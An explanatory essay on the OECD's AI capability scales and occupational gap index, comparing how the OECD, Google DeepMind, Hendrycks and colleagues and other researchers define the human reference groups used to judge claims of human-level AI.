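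### What the gap index shows

The published results are for groups of occupations. InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks* (2026) reports these values:

| Occupational group | Gap index |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Educational instruction | 5.8 |
| Community and social services | 6.4 |

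Billing clerks, file clerks, bookkeepers and data entry keyers have gaps at or near zero. Chief executives, firefighters, psychiatrists and judges are among those with the largest gaps. Production and food preparation jobs have small gaps even though robots are only at level 2, because the gap also depends on how much an occupation demands. OECD staff noted in 2025 that many jobs need only the lower levels. The OECD also expected robots to affect jobs wherever employers can standardise the objects and surroundings, as they do in factories.

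The index is probably a total across the nine scales, because a value of 6.4 is too large for an average. With the ratings of November 2024, even an occupation that needed level 5 on every scale would have an average gap of about 2.6 levels. Digital Watch also refers to a "total gap index". If it is a total, the highest possible value is 23, and community and social service occupations, at 6.4, require on average only about 0.7 of a level more per scale than AI has reached. The gaps in the teacher example add up to 7 on just three scales, more than the 5.8 for educational instruction on all nine. This may be because the OECD chose an especially demanding task for the example, or because it later judged the required levels to be lower.

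However, a total treats a step on one scale as equal to a step on any other, and the treatment of hallucination shows that the steps are not equivalent. Two occupations with the same total can also be exposed to different technologies. The OECD found that some occupations are most exposed to systems that use language and reasoning, and others to robots and machine vision. The separate gaps on the nine scales are therefore more useful than the total for anyone planning to retrain workers.

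If the index uses the published ratings, the best-system rule means that a gap of zero shows only that, for each required ability, some AI system is good enough. The language ability may come from an LLM, the problem solving from a symbolic planner and the vision from a third system. Someone has to combine them, and the OECD warns that narrow capabilities at the lower levels may be hard to integrate into one general system. For billing clerks that difficulty may not matter much, because software companies have strong reasons to build the combination. It matters more for production work, where a robot needs vision, manipulation and some judgement at the same time.

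The OECD does not present the index as a forecast of job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and what societies want. InvestmentNews contrasts two cases described by Jeffrey Roach, chief economist at the US financial firm LPL Financial. Lower costs had increased demand for scans, so diagnostic imaging centres were hiring in spring 2026, although many people had expected AI to replace some of their staff. Demand for bookkeeping, however, had fallen.

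The OECD also uses the index to consider a scenario in which AI's cognitive capabilities rise by one level. InvestmentNews reports that high exposure would then spread from clerical work to computer and mathematical occupations, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences. If the scenario starts from the ratings of November 2024, part of that rise has probably already happened.

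## Which humans the scales refer to, and what this means for claims of human-level AI

The top of every OECD scale is full human equivalence, but "human" refers to different people on different scales. On the Creativity scale, it changes between levels 4 and 5. At level 4, AI matches the creativity of the general population. The OECD's example is a wedding speech that links events in the couple's lives in a funny but suitable way. At level 5, AI matches world-class creators by doing things hardly anyone could do, such as designing a fashion style that dominates the market or writing an autobiography that becomes an international bestseller.

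On the Manipulation scale, level 5 means working as precisely and efficiently as a skilled human under strict time limits. A level 4 robot can unload a dishwasher, but less efficiently than a human. On the Vision scale, level 5 means matching human vision, with no mention of skill. An AI that reached level 4 on the Creativity, Manipulation and Vision scales would have matched ordinary people in creativity, but it would still be less efficient than they are at unloading a dishwasher and unable to do some visual tasks that they can do.

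The table lists some of what level 5 includes on each scale. The last column is an interpretation, because the OECD rarely says which people it means.

| Scale | Level 5 includes | Who can do this |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Learning any language quickly from little data | Nobody |
| Social interaction | Fitting into any social setting, with unlimited social memory | Nobody |
| Problem solving | Complex problems that cut across science, law, education and medicine | Teams of experts |
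| Creativity | Work on a par with world-class creators | Very few people |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | Deciding whether a file is close enough to the one requested, and whether one can send it | Most office workers |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | Scientific research, public policy decisions and arguing legal cases | Professionals, each in their own field |
| Vision | Seeing under all the conditions that people encounter | Most people with normal sight |
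| Manipulation | Helping a person dress; search and rescue | Carers; trained rescuers |
| Robotic intelligence | Assisting disabled people at home; driving in varied traffic | Carers; experienced drivers |

The office errand at the top of the Metacognition scale looks out of place next to the international bestseller, because ordinary employees do such errands routinely. It is there because José Hernández-Orallo and Kexin-Jiang Chen, who wrote the scale, defined its levels by the demands of the task, without referring to people or AI.

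The OECD lists human baselines among the things it needs to clarify, because the scales "vary in comparing AI to average or expert human performance". It plans either to make the baselines more consistent or to vary them deliberately where the difference reflects a real contrast between what is hard for AI and what is hard for people. Either would be an improvement if the OECD states the reference group for each scale. For example, it would be reasonable to use skilled workers for Manipulation and the general population for Vision if readers knew about it.

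### Level 5 as a test of AGI

The unclear baselines matter most for the OECD's suggestion that level 5 on all nine scales could be a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. The OECD uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that matches the full range of human cognitive and social abilities. Some technology leaders say AGI is close, and the OECD wants governments to be able to check such claims themselves.

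The best argument for the proposal is that it requires breadth. AI's abilities are very uneven, so a company could announce AGI based on excellent results in mathematics while its system still misread a tense meeting. Requiring level 5 on every scale would prevent this, but averaging the scales would not.

The OECD also has evidence for its ratings. For Vision, its experts sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600. Half performed at level 2, three applications at level 4 and none at level 5. The experts then rated 32 component abilities, such as detecting motion, using the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and GPT-4o's answers, and reached a similar result. The OECD also doesn't sell AI, so it gains nothing by announcing AGI early.

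However, the evidence is thinnest at level 5, the level where it matters most for testing a claim of AGI. Elena Messina, who wrote the Manipulation scale, found 11 benchmark tasks for the lower levels but no benchmark that fully covered level 4 or 5. Until the OECD or someone else develops such tests, experts would have to rely largely on judgement to assess a claim of AGI.

A more basic difficulty is that a typical adult would not reach level 5 on all nine scales. Nobody can learn any language from a small set of examples, and very few people write international bestsellers, yet we would not say that people who can't do these things lack human-level intelligence. Level 5 on every scale is closer to describing the best people in every field combined. An AI that reached it would clearly deserve to be called human-level, but one that fell short might still be more capable than any single person.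 For example, a system at level 5 on eight scales and level 4 on Creativity would be as creative as the general population and far beyond it in most other ways.

The benchmark also includes physical work, although the OECD's description of AGI mentions only cognitive and social abilities. A system that could do every office job but control no robot would fail on the Manipulation and Robotic intelligence scales. Including physical work makes sense for labour policy, since many jobs involve it, but it makes less sense for judging danger. The OECD suggests that governments can weigh "AGI-level" risks against evidence of where AI has not reached level 5, but some serious risks don't require AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists several kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including AI that runs sophisticated cyberattacks on power grids, which would not require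 physical skills.

### Why AI could be strong in literacy and middling in language

According to the OECD's 2021 exercise, AI could outperform 90% of adults in literacy. Three years later, the OECD's experts judged that the best language models only just earned a 3 out of 5 for Language. These results are compatible, although they may seem to conflict.

Literacy tests and the Language scale cover different tasks. A literacy question asks for an answer based on a text that comes with it. The Language scale has six dimensions: meaning, the use of speech and writing, the number of languages, access to knowledge, reasoning and learning. Two of the failings that held the language models back were that they invented facts and couldn't keep learning while in use. A literacy test largely misses both, because the correct answer is usually on the page and the test taker doesn't need to remember anything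 the next day.

The comparison groups also differ. The 90% refers to a measured population, but the levels of the Language scale do not correspond to any measured group, and level 5 exceeds any individual's ability.

The OECD orders the Language levels by difficulty for AI, but a person's abilities do not follow that order. An adult who speaks only English fits level 1 on the number of languages, because that level describes a monolingual system, and level 5 on learning, because people keep learning throughout their lives. A Language rating of 3 for AI therefore does not place it above or below the average adult.

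The 2021 estimate was also more generous in allowing a year to prepare a system. The literacy estimate is more useful to an employer who wants AI to find information in insurance forms, and the language rating to one who wants an assistant that learns the firm's habits over several months.

### Skilled adults, educated adults and everyone

Other researchers have tried to specify more exactly which humans they mean. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) criticised an earlier definition of AGI as AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, because it does not specify which tasks or which people. They compare AI with adults who have the relevant skill, such as adults who are literate and fluent in English for the task of writing in English. "Competent" AI performs at least as well as the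 median skilled adult, "Expert" AI reaches the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" AI the 99th. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, and physical tasks are not required.

Morris and colleagues consider "Competent AGI", level 2 of this framework, the best match for many older ideas of AGI. Human-level AI is therefore near the bottom of their scale but at the top of the OECD's. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals one level below "Competent AGI", as "Emerging AGI". These models were competent at short essays and simple code, but not at most tasks.

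The OECD objects that DeepMind's definition of superhuman AGI, a system that outperforms 100% of humans across all tasks, is abstract and hard to measure. This is true of DeepMind's highest level, but the median of skilled adults is much easier to measure, at least for tasks that many people have learned. It is harder to decide who counts as skilled. For example, the median person who knows the rules of chess plays far worse than the median tournament player, so AI would have passed the two at very different times.

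Google DeepMind has since changed its reference group. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. The people and the AI systems would do the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same instructions and tools. Researchers would then report what percentage of the sample a system outperforms in each of ten faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition. This is close to how the OECD uses its adult survey, except that it leaves out less educated adults and covers far more than literacy and numeracy. It is still a proposal, and the paper reports large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

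They regard a system that beats the median in all ten faculties as likely to perform well in many real-world situations. This standard is also stricter than it sounds, because few people are above the median in everything. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be. People who are good at one tend to be good at others, so the actual share is higher, but it is still well below half. Far fewer people would meet the OECD's requirement of level 5 on every scale.

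Hendrycks and colleagues chose a well-educated adult. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds such a person's cognitive versatility and proficiency, and they divide cognition into ten areas based on a leading psychological theory of human abilities. Each area is worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%:

| Area | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
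| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |

These percentages are points for solving tasks, so 57% does not mean that GPT-5 outperformed 57% of adults. GPT-5 had full marks for reading and mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. A system could score 90% and still be unable to store such memories, so the paper recommends reporting all ten results. The project's website gives scores only for these two models, and today's models are considerably stronger.

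The reference group also has to meet a higher standard than its name suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain in their limitations section that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in the test, which is more than having a college degree. Many graduates have forgotten their calculus and could not describe the aims of the Congress of Vienna, so they might well score below 100% on a test meant to show whether AI has reached their level.

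### Using the world population

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, go furthest and compare AI with everyone alive. They give each question a difficulty level L that depends on the share p of the world population who would answer it correctly:

L = −log_B(p)

The base B sets how much rarer success becomes with each level. With B = 10, one level up means that a tenth as many people can answer the question. A question that half of all people can answer has a level of 0.3, one that 10% can answer has a level of 1, and one that 1% can answer has a level of 2. A question that only one person on Earth could answer would be at about level 10, so the scale extends beyond the point where most tests for the general population run out of hard questions.

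Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues therefore started with results from existing tests, such as PISA, and asked language models to estimate the success rate for the whole world. A model received the question and its answer, a description of the people who had taken the test, and their success rate. Its estimate took into account schooling, age, language and what people forget after leaving school.

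To check the method, the researchers gave models the results of one subgroup, such as women or younger people, and had them predict the results of everyone who had taken the same test. On ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests, the models' predictions had an average error of 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 points when the subgroup's own results were used as the estimate. The predictions' correlation with the true results was above 0.92. On TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science for schoolchildren, the models' error was 12 to 16 points. Their predictions had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true results, lower than the 0.83 for the subgroup's own results.

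Even the good result is limited evidence for the world estimates. The subgroup was always part of the group that the models had to predict, which makes the task easier. Using the scores of 15-year-old students to estimate how adults without any schooling would do is a much larger step, and there is no true figure to check the estimate against. Romero and colleagues also warn that language models have Western and English-speaking biases, and that the error grew with cultural distance. Comparing AI with everyone alive removes the bias of comparing it with whoever was easy to recruit, but the model that makes the estimates may reintroduce some of that bias.

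The study is still relevant to the OECD's scales because it shows how much the meaning of "one level higher" can vary between scales when nobody has measured it on people. Hernández-Orallo and his co-authors started from scales with levels from 0 to 5 and expected each step up to make success ten times rarer. They estimated that a step made success about 32 times rarer for the volume of material in a task, 7 times rarer for metacognition and 5 times rarer for knowledge, but made hardly any difference for comprehension. These numbers are rough. For social cognition, the supposedly harder questions even came out easier, probably because there were too few of them.

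### When AI passed each group

An analysis by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, posted on the online forum LessWrong, shows how far the choice of group moves the date of human-level AI. The Lab started from a method by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that places models and benchmarks on one scale of difficulty, even if the models never took the same tests. It then added groups of people as though they were models, using human scores from the literature:

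| Human group | Estimated capability | When AI passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average humans | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain experts | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Top performers | 4.53 | Forecast for October 2027 |

For comparison, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.81. The same data and models therefore put the arrival of human-level AI in 2022 if "human" means an average person and in 2025 if it means an expert. AI has since solved open problems in mathematics, so the forecast date for matching top performers may already be too late in that field.

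The dates are less certain than they appear in the table, partly because most groups have only two to four scores. The "average humans" are largely online crowd workers, not a representative sample like the OECD's. On one mathematics benchmark, one computer science PhD student represents skilled generalists and one three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad represents top performers. Experts' scores also vary. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, one group of experts scored 81% and another 70%, so a model that scored 75% would have beaten only the second group.

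One reader objected that the claims can't be true in any ordinary sense, because average people, generalists and experts all still have jobs. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab replied that real experts had taken these tests, with limited time, and done worse than leading models. Both points are fair, because the tests used questions with fixed answers and left out the colleagues, unclear instructions and weeks of follow-up that real jobs involve.

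The results also cover only technical and scientific skills. The Lab removed eight of its 38 benchmarks because what is hard for people in them differs from what is hard for AI. Most of the eight are tests of common sense or simple visual puzzles. When the Lab put them back, average humans ranked above domain experts, which is implausible. The average humans had mostly taken common-sense tests, which count as difficult because they are hard for AI, while the experts had taken science tests. Filling in estimates for the missing scores moved most expert groups back above the average humans, so much of the problem is a lack of data.

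The choice of tasks can thus matter as much as the choice of people. By the Lab's account, AI passed domain experts in 2025, but OECD staff judged that same year that AI was still well behind humans on every scale. The Lab had excluded the tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, while the OECD had put many of them near the top of its scales.
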